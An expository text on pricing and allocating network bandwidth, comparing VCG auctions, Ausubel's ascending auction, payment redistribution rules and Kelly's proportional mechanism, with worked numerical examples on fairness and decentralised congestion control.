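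Even so, nobody has to see a whole function to check the result. Lahaie and Parkes describe a simple procedure that proves the allocation is efficient, does the same for the allocation with each user absent, and gives the differences in value that determine the payments. On the example link this takes five numbers. Three are prices: 1.118 for the actual split, 0.5 when user 2 has the whole link, and 1 when user 1 does. The other two are the losses of 0.553 and 0.211, which the users who bear them can confirm. But someone must already know the answer to announce these numbers. An operator that doesn't know it has to collect full reports or search for it by asking questions.

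### Families with few parameters

Reports can be short if the operator already knows the general shape of the users' valuation functions. If every function has the form a√x, each user reports only a, and truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy. In *Mechanism Design for Large Scale Network Utility Maximization*, Zhang and Vasal (2020) let users choose from a finite set of types, each with a known valuation function, so a report takes only a few bits. A supercomputing centre has also run an auction with a finite menu of bids.

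Honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy if a user's true valuation lies outside the family of functions it can report. Suppose user 2 values a rate of 0.2 at 1, values lower rates proportionally less and gains nothing from higher ones. No function of the form a√x describes this, so user 2 has no honest report. Its best report is the one that gets it a rate of exactly 0.2, which is a = 1 if user 1 reports a = 2, but a = 2 if user 1 reports a = 4. User 2 therefore has to guess what user 1 will report, which VCG was supposed to make unnecessary.

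Zhang and Vasal also show that the payments become simpler as the number of users grows. Each user then has so little effect on the others that its VCG payment approaches the shadow price times the capacity it uses. The operator can charge that amount without working out what the others would have received in each user's absence. With finitely many users, this charge is not exactly the VCG payment, so a user may gain by lying. That gain falls with the square of the number of users, so ten times as many users reduce it to about a hundredth.

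### Revealing demand only as needed

Ausubel's ascending auction reaches the VCG outcome without requiring users to report their complete valuation functions. The operator announces a low price per unit and gradually raises it. At each price, the users say how much they want. Whenever a user's rivals together want less than the whole link, the user "clinches" the remainder at the current price. The auction ends when total demand equals capacity.

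In the example, both users want the whole link until the price reaches 0.5:

| Price | User 1 wants | User 2 wants | User 1 has clinched | User 2 has clinched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.907 | 0.227 | 0.773 | 0.093 |
| 1.118 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each user pays for each increment of capacity at the price at which it clinched that increment. The totals are 0.553 for user 1 and 0.211 for user 2, the same as under VCG. User 1 no longer gains by asking for less to keep the price down. If it asks for only 0.6 throughout, the auction ends at a price of 0.791 and user 1 pays 0.368 for a rate worth 1.549. Its payoff is then 1.182, compared with 1.236 if it bids honestly.

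The auction hides what users would have paid above the final price. The operator learns that user 1's 0.8 of the link is worth at least 0.894 to that user, but not that it is worth 1.789, so the operator has less information to exploit later. User 2 gets less protection because it has told the operator how much it wants at every price from 0.5 to 1.118, which reveals its marginal values for all but the first 0.2 of the link. User 2 also still had to work out how it would use rates much higher than the one it received. The auction therefore reduces what users must disclose more than it reduces the work of determining their own valuations.

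Ausubel's ascending auction also gives up some of VCG's protection against strategic behaviour. Ausubel proves that honest bidding is an ex post perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every stage it is a best reply to honest bidding by the others, whatever their valuations. It is not a dominant strategy, because users may react to one another's bids. Suppose user 2 can see user 1's bids and will drop out unless user 1 asks for the whole link. User 1 then does better by asking for slightly less. However, people may find an ascending price easier to understand. Ausubel cites a 1987 experiment by John Kagel and colleagues in which bidders for a single item came closer to their dominant strategy with a rising price than in a sealed second-price auction.

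Ausubel's *An Efficient Dynamic Auction for Heterogeneous Commodities* extends the approach to several commodities, which could be different links or time slots. The operator announces a price for each one, and users reply with the quantities they want.

An auction that reveals less about bidders' valuations can require them to send more bits. Nisan and Segal compare two auctions for a single item whose value to each bidder is between 1 and 2. If the price rises in steps of 0.01, the ascending auction may need 100 rounds, with each bidder sending one bit per round. A sealed bid rounded to the nearest 0.01 takes about seven bits and a single round. On a network where demand changes from second to second, the ascending auction might not finish before the users' valuations change.

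## What else does VCG cost the network and its users?

After users submit their reports, the operator has to compute an allocation and payments, which can be slow. The payments can also raise too little for an operator that wants revenue, or take too much from users who own the network and would rather keep the money.

### One more optimisation for each user

With R users, VCG requires solving up to R + 1 optimisation problems. One finds the allocation, and each of the others leaves out one user who receives bandwidth. Users who receive nothing need no separate calculation, because leaving them out would not change the allocation.

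The computation is manageable when valuation functions are concave. On a single link, the operator can use the users' reports to search for the price at which demand matches capacity. Each trial halves the range of possible prices, so 20 trials narrow it by a factor of about a million. For 1,000 users, the full computation takes about 20 million small calculations, which a computer can do in roughly a second.

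Zhang and Vasal point out that VCG needs all the reports in one place, whereas networks mostly set rates through distributed algorithms such as TCP. To use VCG, an operator might have to change software that is already in use everywhere.

The best allocation becomes hard to compute when requests are all-or-nothing. Suppose each user wants a fixed rate along a fixed route and has no use for less. With 50 requests, the operator has about 10¹⁵ sets to choose from, and comparing marginal values no longer finds the best one. This is a combinatorial auction, in which bidders value bundles of items. Here the items are links and a bundle is a route. Nisan and Ronen (2011) explain in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that finding the best allocation in such an auction is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Even getting within a factor of about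 √L of the greatest welfare, where L is the number of items, is just as hard in general.

### Why an approximate optimum can make honesty costly

An operator short of time might use a greedy rule that grants requests in descending order of value per unit of rate. Suppose a small user needs 0.2 of a link and values it at 3, while a large user needs the whole link and values it at 10. The small user's value per unit is 15 and the large user's is 10, so the greedy rule serves the small user. The large user then no longer fits, and welfare is 3 instead of 10.

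Under the VCG payment formula, the small user pays 10 for this allocation, the value the large user would have had otherwise. The allocation is worth only 3 to the small user, who therefore loses 7 by reporting truthfully. If the small user had reported a value of 1, the greedy rule would have served the large user, and the small user would have paid nothing.

The dominance proof fails here because the operator has not found the true maximum. Nisan and Ronen observe that, with these payments, a user's only reason to lie is to lead the algorithm to a better allocation. But each user has to guess what the others will report, and several may lie at once. No bidder has a dominant strategy in their example, an auction that gives an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest,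 Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, Bob would then do better to bid just below Alice, and Carol may win if one of them bids below her.

Some approximations preserve the incentive to report honestly. Quantised VCG does, as does any other rule that fixes a list of allocations before users submit their reports and then finds the exact best one on the list. Computer scientists call such a rule maximal in its range. A much cruder example gives the entire network to whichever user values it most. That takes almost no computing, but with R users it guarantees only 1/R of the greatest possible welfare. *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) notes that a longer list can bring the result closer to the optimum but takes more computing.

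For combinatorial auctions, Nisan and Ronen prove that the VCG formula makes honesty a dominant strategy essentially only when the approximation picks the best allocation from a fixed list. They also show that if the list omits an allocation, and each user wants exactly what that allocation would give them, the operator cannot grant every request even though none of them conflict. Somebody then fails to get a link that no one else wants. Under the crude rule, for instance, two users at opposite ends of a network can never both have service. The theorem assumes that users may place arbitrarily high values on any bundle, and Nisan and Ronen leave open whether it holds for bounded values or randomised algorithms.

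The operator could also drop the VCG formula. If it already knows how much bandwidth each user needs, it can keep the greedy rule and charge each successful user the lowest amount that user could have reported and still received service. In the example, the small user pays 2. Its report determines whether it gets service but not the price, so it has no reason to lie. The greedy rule still produces the same bad allocation, with welfare of 3.

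Nisan and Ronen propose a "second chance" mechanism to improve the allocation itself. Each user reports a valuation and may also suggest a different set of reports for the operator to feed to the algorithm. The operator tries every suggestion, judges the resulting allocations by the original reports, and keeps the best one. The small user can report 3 honestly and suggest that the operator try 1, which leads to the allocation worth 10. Users have a good reason to be honest because they can have the operator test a lie they think might help. Honesty is still not a dominant strategy, because a user might know of a profitable lie that the suggestions cannot capture.

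### Full links that earn nothing

VCG can also fail to raise money, even when the efficient allocation is easy to compute. Suppose two links in series each have capacity 1. Each link has one short user, and one long user needs both links. All three users value rate x at x. The efficient allocation gives each short user a whole link, for a total welfare of 2.

If the short user on the first link left, the other two users could get a total value of at most 1, because they share the second link. The second short user already gets 1. So the first short user's presence doesn't reduce the others' total value, and it pays nothing. The same is true of the second short user. The operator earns nothing from two full links, although the long user would have paid up to 1 for them. If the operator had posted a price on each link instead, the two prices would have had to total at least 1 to keep the long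 user out, so revenue would have been at least 1.

If one short user actually leaves, the other competes with the long user for the link they share, and revenue is 1. The extra bidder therefore reduces revenue from 1 to 0. A higher bid can also reduce revenue. If the second short user values rate x at vx, with v between 0 and 1, the first short user pays 1 − v and the second pays nothing, so revenue falls as v rises.

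Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give an example with the same structure, in which two bidders who would pay $2 billion each for a spectrum licence each get one for nothing. They consider this weakness decisive against VCG in most practical applications. Their standard for acceptable revenue is the core, the set of outcomes that no group including the seller could improve on by trading among themselves. The two-link outcome is outside the core because the operator and the long user would both gain if the operator sold the long user both links for 0.5. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that VCG revenue equals the lowest revenue in the core if the VCG outcome is in the core, and is lower otherwise.

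The trouble arises because the long user wants less of one link when the other becomes more expensive. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if all users treat the goods as substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, the outcome is always in the core and an extra bidder cannot lower revenue. Units of bandwidth on a single link are substitutes when valuation functions are concave.

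In the two-user example, VCG collects 0.764, while charging the shadow price would collect 1.118. The gap is proportionally smaller with ten users of each type on a link ten times as large, where VCG collects 10.98, compared with 11.18. But a larger market does not always help on the two-link network. With ten users of each kind, each able to use one unit, and links of capacity 10, the short users still pay nothing.

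No other efficient mechanism would earn more on average. Ausubel and Milgrom's version of the revenue equivalence theorem applies if users' valuation functions are independent random draws from a smoothly connected set and losers neither pay nor receive money. Every efficient mechanism then collects the same expected payment from each user, even if honesty is only an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. To earn more, the operator must give up some efficiency. For example, it could enter its own bid of 0.5 per unit on each link. Each short user would then pay 0.5 and honesty would still be dominant, but a link whose only user valued it at 0.4 per unit would go unused.

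### One customer under two names

Suppose the two links now have no short users. The long user still values the whole route at 1 per unit of rate, and a new customer values it at only 0.8. If both report honestly, the new customer loses. Now suppose the new customer registers under two names, each asking for one link and reporting a value of x. To the operator, these look like the two short users in the previous example. Both names win and pay nothing, so the customer gets the whole route free and welfare falls from 1 to 0.8.

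The trick carries some risk. If the long user's value had been 1.5, each name would have paid 0.5, a total of 1, which is more than the route is worth to the customer. The customer could have avoided this loss by reporting a higher value under each name, but that would not have prevented a loss if a genuine short user had bid against one of the names.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that no other efficient mechanism can prevent this either. To apply their argument to the same two links, suppose an efficient mechanism makes it a dominant strategy to be honest under a single name. If the long user values the route at 1.2 and two short users value their links at 1 each, the short users should win. Either could have won by reporting just over 0.2, so neither can pay more than about 0.2. A single customer who values each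 link at 1 must then pay no more than about 0.4 for both, or it would split into two names. But a customer who values each link at 0.5, and so should lose to the long user, could then get both links for about 0.4 by reporting 1 for each, so honesty is not a dominant strategy after all.

VCG is safe from bidding under false names on a single link with concave functions, because this case meets a condition that Yokoo and colleagues identify: the more users there are, the less a newcomer adds to welfare. In the two-user example with five slices, user 1 pays 0.553 for four slices. If user 1 split into two names, each bidding for two slices, each name would pay user 2's two highest losing bids, 0.185 and 0.142, and the total would rise to 0.655.

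### Losing bidders who collude

Two separate customers can use the same trick. Suppose the long user again values bandwidth at 1 per unit, and each link has a short user who values it at 0.4. If everyone reports truthfully, the long user wins and pays 0.8. If the short users agree to report 1 each, they win both links and pay nothing. Each gains 0.4, the operator loses 0.8 and welfare falls from 1 to 0.8.

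A short user acting alone would win the link but pay 0.6 for it. Once both report 1, however, neither can gain by reporting honestly again, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

Users of a single link can collude too, but they have a reason to break the agreement. If both users in the two-user example report a tenth of their true values, the split stays the same and their payments fall by 90%. User 2's payoff rises from 0.236 to 0.426. But if user 2 then reports honestly while user 1 keeps to the agreement, user 2's payoff rises further, to 0.820.

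VCG can also discourage useful mergers. In the original two-link example, the two short users pay nothing as separate firms. If they merged and bid as one, they would pay the long user's loss of 1. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that such firms would merge only if the merger created more value than this extra payment.

### Returning the payments to the users

If the users own the network, any money that leaves the group is a loss to them. In the two-user example, the users pay a total of 0.764, about a third of the 2.236 they get from the link. They would prefer payments that always sum to zero, with some users compensating others.

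Green and Laffont showed that no efficient mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy can always make the payments sum to zero. In the two-user example, such a mechanism has to charge each user r a Groves payment, hᵣ − Oᵣ(x), where Oᵣ(x) is the other user's reported value. The two reported values add up to total welfare, so the payments sum to zero only if h₁ + h₂ equals welfare. But h₁ depends only on user 2's report, and h₂ only on user 1's. If user 2 switches from reporting no use for the link to reporting √x, h₁ + h₂ changes by the same amount whatever user 1 reports. Welfare, however, rises by 1 if user 1 does not want the link and by only 0.236 if user 1 reports 2√x.

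The operator cannot refund the payments in equal shares without giving users a reason to misreport. If user 2 reported honestly, it would get back 0.382, for a total payoff of 0.618. Reporting 1.2√x instead would raise user 1's payment, and therefore the refund, increasing user 2's payoff to 0.663.

Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* bases each user's refund on an amount that the user cannot influence. The operator holds the other users' reports fixed, finds the smallest total that VCG could collect over all the reports this user could make, and refunds the user 1/R of that minimum. Each user's minimum is at most what VCG actually collects, so the R refunds never add up to more than the operator has received. On a single link with concave functions, the minimum is what the operator would collect if the user were absent.

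With only two users this is zero, because a user who has the link alone pays nothing. Adding a third user with value √x makes refunds possible:

| | Rate | VCG payment | Refund | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.667 | 0.598 | 0.195 | 0.402 |
| User 2 | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.255 | −0.060 |
| User 3 | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.255 | −0.060 |
| Total | 1 | 0.987 | 0.705 | 0.283 |

About 71 percent of the money goes back, and the two small users end up with both bandwidth and a little cash.

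If every user needs the whole link, Cavallo's rule refunds all of the payments except 2/R of the gap between the second- and third-highest values, where R is the number of users. In his example, four users have values of 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8 and the refunds total 6.5, leaving 1.5. The leftover shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. But if users could have any valuation over the possible outcomes, including preferences about what others receive, no refund would be possible, because any user could report a valuation that reduced total payments to zero.

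Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the rule that returns the largest fraction of the payments in the worst case. Hervé Moulin found the same rule independently for users who want one unit each. Each refund is a weighted sum of the other users' bids, with weights that alternate between positive and negative. For a single indivisible link, the fraction that stays unreturned is at most

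(R − 1)/(2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1).

With ten users this is under 2 percent, compared with 20 percent under Cavallo's rule. Cavallo's rule can still do better on average when there are few users. With four users whose values are random numbers between 0 and 1, it leaves 0.10 on average, while the worst-case rule leaves 0.17. With eight or more users, the worst-case rule leaves less.

These guarantees are much weaker for divisible bandwidth. If the operator cuts a link into ten slices and marginal values never rise, Guo and Conitzer's rule guarantees a refund of 96 percent with 30 users, 8 percent with 12 and nothing with 11. Finer slices improve the allocation but require more users before any refund is certain. Suppose a link has one unit of capacity, and three users can each use up to half of it and value it at 2 per unit. VCG collects 2, but if any one user were absent, the other two would fit and pay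 nothing, so Cavallo's rule refunds none of the 2.

Balancing the budget exactly requires users to give up something else. Boi Faltings proposed leaving some users out of the allocation and giving them what the others pay. If the operator leaves out one of the three users in the table at random, the users' total payoff averages 1.96, compared with 2.17 under Cavallo's rule and 1.46 under plain VCG. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet's mechanism balances the budget and keeps the allocation efficient, but honesty is then only an equilibrium that depends on users' beliefs about one another. Some users may also end up worse off than if they stayed out.

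Refunds also bring back the problem of false names on a single link. If user 3 in the table registered a second name that asked for no bandwidth, that name would receive a quarter of the payments, raising user 3's total refund from 0.255 to 0.438. The operator therefore needs a closed list of members before it can safely return money.

### Commercial carriers and shared networks

Low revenue is the most serious objection for a profit-seeking carrier, but how much it matters depends on the traffic. On a busy link with many similar customers, VCG revenue is close to what charging the shadow price would raise. The risk of low revenue is greatest where customers who need several links compete with customers who need only one. The carrier has no interest in refunds. False names are less of a threat in its ordinary business than in an open online market, because it usually has contracts with identifiable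 customers, but contracts do not stop separate customers from colluding.

Zero revenue is not a problem for a research network owned by its members, since the two short users keep the whole welfare of 2. Collusion still matters because it can give bandwidth to the wrong users. If the colluding short users valued their links at 0.01 each instead of 0.4, welfare would fall from 1 to 0.02. Because the members are known, false names are harder to use and refunds are safer, but members may object to paying different amounts for the same thing. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example in which two bidders make the same bid for a first unit, win one unit each, and pay 8 and 1. If the network has running costs, the members can put the payments towards those costs instead of refunding them, but VCG may not raise enough.

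## How does Kelly's mechanism work with one number per user?

Under Kelly's mechanism, each user names a sum of money and pays exactly that sum, and the operator works out how much bandwidth it buys. Users do not describe what bandwidth is worth to them.

### Sharing one link

On a link of capacity C, user r bids wᵣ, pays wᵣ and receives the rate

xᵣ = C × wᵣ/(w₁ + … + w_R).

If two users bid 3 and 1, the first gets three quarters of the link. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026), which also calls this rule the proportional mechanism, describes it as far simpler and more intuitive than VCG. The operator divides each user's bid by the total of all bids, and doesn't have to work out what would have happened if any user were absent.

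Every user pays the same price per unit of rate, which is the sum of all the bids divided by C. Under VCG, user 2 paid about 50% more per unit than user 1.

A user gains nothing on a single link by bidding under two names. If user 1 replaces a bid of 0.894 with two bids of 0.447, the total of the bids stays the same, so the price doesn't change and the two names together receive what the one name would have. Under VCG, bidding under two names raised user 1's bill from 0.553 to 0.655 when the link was cut into five slices.

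### What a price-taking user bids

A user who treats the unit price λ as fixed expects a bid of w to buy a rate of w/λ, and so chooses w to maximise

Uᵣ(w/λ) − w.

The best bid is λ times the rate that the user would buy at that price, which is the rate where U′ᵣ(xᵣ) = λ.

In the two-user example, user 1's value is 2√x, so at price λ user 1 wants a rate of 1/λ² and bids 1/λ. User 2, whose value is √x, wants a quarter as much and bids 1/(4λ). On a link of capacity 1, the price equals the sum of the bids, so λ = 5/(4λ). The link's shadow price λ is therefore √(5/4), or about 1.118.

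| | Bid and payment | Rate | Value | Payoff | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.894 | 0.8 | 1.789 | 0.894 | 0.553 |
| User 2 | 0.224 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 0.224 | 0.211 |

The split is efficient. The operator collects 1.118, compared with 0.764 under VCG, because both users now pay the shadow price for all their bandwidth, not only for the last small amount.

The operator also learns less. From a bid of 0.894 for a rate of 0.8, it can infer that user 1's marginal value at that rate is 1.118, but not that the whole rate is worth 1.789. User 1 does not need to know this total value either, only whether a little more bandwidth would be worth the current price.

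However, "one number per user" slightly understates the communication involved. The right bid depends on the price, which depends on everyone's bids, so users may have to bid several times to find it, and may never find it if they react too strongly. Suppose the two users start with bids of 0.4 and 0.1, which make the price 0.5. At that price their best bids are 2 and 0.5, but these raise the price to 2.5, where their best bids are 0.4 and 0.1 again, so the price alternates between 0.5 and 2.5 forever. The split stays at 0.8 and 0.2 throughout, but only because the two functions have the same shape. If each user instead moves halfway towards the best bid in each round, the price goes from 0.5 to 1.5, 1.167 and 1.119, and soon settles at 1.118.

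### From one link to a network

On a network, a user's money has to buy the same rate on every link of a route. Kelly's rule is that the operator takes the bids as given and chooses the rates that maximise

w₁ log x₁ + … + w_R log x_R

within the capacity of every link. The function wᵣ log xᵣ is a surrogate valuation function: the operator uses it in place of the user's own function, which it does not know.

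The logarithm has a convenient property. Its slope is wᵣ/xᵣ, so at the maximum

wᵣ/xᵣ = λᵣ,

where λᵣ is now the sum of the shadow prices on user r's route. Multiplying both sides by xᵣ shows that charging the user λᵣ for each unit of rate brings in exactly wᵣ. The operator can therefore charge every link's shadow price and still keep to the sum that each user named. With only one link, all users have the same λ, and the formula reduces to the proportional rule.

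In the earlier network of two links in a row, each of capacity 1, one long-route user has value 2√x and each link has a local user with value √x. The efficient rates are all 0.5, and each link's shadow price is 0.707. Price-taking users bid 0.707 for the long route and 0.354 for each local one. The long-route user pays twice as much as a local user for the same rate because its traffic uses both links.

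Under Kelly's mechanism, price-taking users also pay for the two links that earned nothing under VCG. In that example, all three users valued rate x at x, and the efficient allocation gave each short user a whole link. The shadow price of each link is 1, so each short user pays 1 and has a payoff of zero, and the operator collects 2.

### Why price-taking users reach the efficient allocation

These examples follow from a theorem in Kelly's 1997 paper. Kelly called finding the efficient allocation the "system problem". As *A Survey of Smart Data Pricing* (2012) explains, he showed that it splits into problems that the users and the network can solve separately.

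In the user problem, user r takes the price λᵣ as given and chooses the bid wᵣ that maximises Uᵣ(wᵣ/λᵣ) − wᵣ, which requires only the user's own valuation function. In the network problem, the operator takes the bids as given and chooses the rates xᵣ that maximise the sum of the terms wᵣ log xᵣ, without needing any user's valuation function.

The theorem has two parts. If a set of bids, rates and prices solves the network problem and every user problem at once, the rates also solve the system problem. Such a set always exists if the valuation functions are increasing and concave.

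For the first part, suppose the rates x and the bids w are related in this way. Then each user with a positive rate has U′ᵣ(xᵣ) = λᵣ, and each user who bids nothing has U′ᵣ(0) ≤ λᵣ. Let y be any other feasible allocation. As in the proof for a single link, moving from x to y changes user r's value by at most λᵣ(yᵣ − xᵣ). Each λᵣ is a sum of link prices, so the total of these bounds over all users equals the sum, over all links, of each link's shadow price times the change in its load. A link with a positive price is already full, so its load cannot rise, and a link with a price of zero adds nothing to the sum. Welfare therefore cannot increase, so x is efficient.

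The second part starts from an efficient allocation and its shadow prices, with each user bidding wᵣ = λᵣxᵣ. No price-taking user wants to change this bid, because the user's marginal value equals the price, or is at most the price if the user's rate is zero. The operator has no reason to change the rates either, because they satisfy wᵣ/xᵣ = λᵣ, the condition for solving the network problem.

If the valuation functions are strictly concave, there is only one efficient allocation, and price-taking users reach it in equilibrium. Under VCG, the allocation can be inefficient if users play a Nash equilibrium in which they misreport their valuations.

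The theorem requires each user's value to be a concave function of its bandwidth, and without this an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose only the two voice calls share the link, each needing 0.6 of its capacity, and they are worth 3 and 2. At a unit price below 3.33, both callers want service, and together they want more than the whole link. Between 3.33 and 5, only the first caller bids, and its bid for 0.6 of the link is too small to sustain the price. Above 5, nobody bids. No price is consistent with the bids it produces, so there is no price-taking equilibrium.

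The theorem also assumes that users ignore their own effect on the price. Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, calls this reasonable if there are many users. It is less plausible in the two-user example, where user 1's bid makes up 80 percent of the price and user 1 would gain by bidding less.

*A Survey of Smart Data Pricing* describes a 1998 proposal by Courcoubetis and colleagues for software agents that choose each user's bid. The agents add overhead because someone has to install them on users' devices, and the network needs extra servers to recompute the rates at short intervals.

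### Proportional fairness

The rates that maximise the sum of the terms wᵣ log xᵣ are called proportionally fair. An equivalent definition uses percentage changes. A feasible allocation x is proportionally fair for the weights w if every other feasible allocation y satisfies

w₁(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + w_R(y_R − x_R)/x_R ≤ 0.

The inequality means that no change to the allocation can make the weighted percentage gains exceed the weighted percentage losses. It holds at the maximum because, given the slope of the logarithm, a small step from x towards y changes the sum of the logarithms in proportion to the left-hand side, and a step away from the maximum cannot increase that sum. Conversely, any allocation x that satisfies the inequality for every y maximizes the sum, because the logarithm is concave.

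With equal weights, proportional fairness gives everyone the same rate on a single link, but not necessarily on a network with several links. Suppose there are two links of capacity 1, with one long-route user who uses both and one local user on each, and all three have weight 1. The long-route user gets 1/3 and each local user gets 2/3. Giving all three users 1/2 is not proportionally fair, because switching to the rates above would lower the long-route user's rate by 33 percent and raise each local user's rate by 33 percent, so the percentage changes add up to more than zero.

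KTH's lecture slides *EP2210 Fairness* extend this to n links in a row, where the long-route user gets 1/(n + 1) and each local user gets n/(n + 1). With nine links, these rates are 0.1 and 0.9. The long-route user takes 0.1 on each of the nine links, which adds up to 0.9 units of capacity, the same as each local user takes. All the links have the same price, so equal payments buy equal amounts of capacity, but the long-route user must spread its amount over nine links.

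Max-min fairness is a common alternative. It makes the smallest rate as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Kelly describes it as giving absolute priority to smaller flows, since no gain to a larger flow, however big, can justify any loss to a smaller one. On two links of equal capacity it gives everyone 1/2, the same as equal shares. To tell the two apart, suppose the second link has capacity 2:

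| Rule | Long-route user | Local user, link 1 | Local user, link 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.423 | 0.577 | 1.577 | 2.577 |
| Greatest total rate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Equal rates leave half of the second link idle. Under max-min fairness, the local user on that link gets the spare capacity, since this lowers nobody else's rate. Under proportional fairness, the long-route user, whose traffic uses both links, also gives up some bandwidth.

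*Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) places these rules in a family that Mo and Walrand introduced. The operator maximises the sum of wᵣxᵣ^(1−α)/(1 − α), or of wᵣ log xᵣ if α = 1. With equal weights, the allocation approaches one with the greatest total rate as α falls to 0, and the max-min fair one as α grows without limit. On two links of capacity 1, the long-route user gets 0.333 when α = 1 and 0.414 when α = 2. Kelly finds that TCP behaves roughly like the α = 2 case, apart from its bias against connections with long round-trip times.

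Only α = 1, which gives logarithmic utility, fits a mechanism in which users name their payments, because a user with weight w then pays w at any price. If α = 2, a user who faces price λ takes a rate of √(w/λ) and pays √(wλ), so the payment rises when other users make the route more expensive.

### Fairness to payments and fairness to people

The weights in Kelly's mechanism are payments, so Princeton's lecture notes *TCP Congestion Control* describe the weighted criterion as proportional fairness "per unit charge". User 1 gets four times as much of the link as user 2 because user 1 pays four times as much. The criterion does not assess whether that is fair to user 2.

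Suppose user 2 is a school that would benefit from bandwidth as much as user 1, but has less money and so would pay only half as much for any given rate. Its valuation function is still √x and its rate is still 0.2. If it could pay only a tenth as much as user 1 for any given rate, it would get a hundredth as much bandwidth. These allocations are efficient because welfare counts value in money. Any objection to them applies to that measure of welfare, and VCG would divide the link in the same way.

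Calling an allocation "fair" rules out little until someone has justified the weights. Kelly shows in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* that every allocation is proportionally fair for some choice of weights, in a model where congestion costs rise with load and every user has a positive rate. He also notes that the weights need not involve money in a network of co-operative users. A university, for example, could weight each department by its number of students and charge nothing.

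When weights are free, though, users can gain bandwidth by using false names. If every name on a link has a weight of 1, a user with three names gets three quarters of the link when sharing it with one other user. An application can gain in the same way by opening several connections if the network treats connections equally. Under Kelly's mechanism, extra names don't help on a single link because the user has to pay for each name's share.

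### Setting rates without a central computer

Solving the network problem in one place on a large network would mean collecting every bid and route and sending back every rate. *Decentralized optimization* (2014) points out that even a perfectly reliable central processor would depend on communication lines subject to delays and failures. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, therefore proposed two classes of algorithm that find the proportionally fair rates without a central processor. Shakkottai and Srikant write that Chiu and Jain had already studied congestion control as a way of sharing a single link, and that the 1998 paper extended this view to networks of any shape.

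Both algorithms replace each link's hard capacity limit with a price that rises with load. The price on link j is pⱼ(yⱼ), where yⱼ is the total rate on the link. For example, if the price equals the load, users who bid a total of 4 receive a total rate of 2 at a price of 2. Johari, Tsitsiklis and Shie Mannor interpret this kind of price as an early warning, because the link begins to signal congestion before it is full.

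In the primal algorithm, the senders adjust their rates gradually:

dxᵣ/dt = κᵣ(wᵣ − xᵣλᵣ).

Here dxᵣ/dt is the speed at which user r's rate changes, κᵣ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the user reacts, and λᵣ is the sum of the current prices pⱼ(yⱼ) along the route. If the unit of money is large enough to keep prices below 1, each router can convey its price by marking that proportion of the packets passing through it. The sender speeds up steadily in proportion to its bid and slows down in proportion to the marks it receives. In the example, if the two users have fixed bids of 0.894 and 0.224, each is sending at 0.5 and the price is 1, the term in brackets is 0.394 for user 1 and −0.276 for user 2. User 1's rate therefore rises and user 2's falls.

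In the dual algorithm, the routers adjust their prices gradually:

dμⱼ/dt = κⱼ(yⱼ − qⱼ(μⱼ)),

and each sender immediately sets its rate to wᵣ/λᵣ, its bid divided by the sum of the prices μⱼ along its route. The function qⱼ is the inverse of pⱼ, so qⱼ(μⱼ) is the load that would justify the current price. The price rises when the actual load is higher than that and falls when it is lower. In a version by Low and Lapsley, qⱼ is simply the link's capacity whenever the price is positive. With the same fixed bids on a link of capacity 1, a price of 0.5 attracts a total rate of 2.236 and therefore rises, a price of 2 attracts only 0.559 and therefore falls, and the price comes to rest at 1.118.

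| | Primal algorithm | Dual algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What changes gradually | Senders' rates | Routers' prices |
| What a router must know | Total load on its link | Total load and its own current price |
| What a router sends | Marks on some packets | The price itself |
| What a sender must know | Its bid, its rate and the marks it receives | Its bid and the total price of its route |

Routers don't need to know the bids, the routes or the number of users. Low (2017) stresses this use of local information in *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control*, and dates the mathematical understanding of Internet congestion control to Kelly's work in the late 1990s.

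### Why the rates settle down

Thousands of senders reacting to one another could in principle chase each other's rates for ever. Kelly and his co-authors ruled this out with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction as a system evolves. For the primal algorithm with fixed bids, it is

V = w₁ log x₁ + … + w_R log x_R − (G₁ + … + G_L),

where L is the number of links and Gⱼ is the area under link j's price curve from zero up to its current load. We can think of Gⱼ as the cost of congestion on that link.

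The slope of V with respect to xᵣ is wᵣ/xᵣ − λᵣ. This is the bracket in the primal algorithm divided by xᵣ, so each sender always moves its rate in the direction that increases V. Multiplying each slope by the speed of the corresponding rate and adding up gives

dV/dt = the sum over all users of (κᵣ/xᵣ)(wᵣ − xᵣλᵣ)².

Squares cannot be negative, so V rises until every bracket is zero. This happens only at V's peak, which is unique because V is strictly concave. V falls without limit as any rate approaches zero or grows very large, so the rates can do neither, and they converge to the peak from any positive starting point. At the peak, xᵣ = wᵣ/λᵣ, so the charge for the marks a sender receives per second equals its bid.

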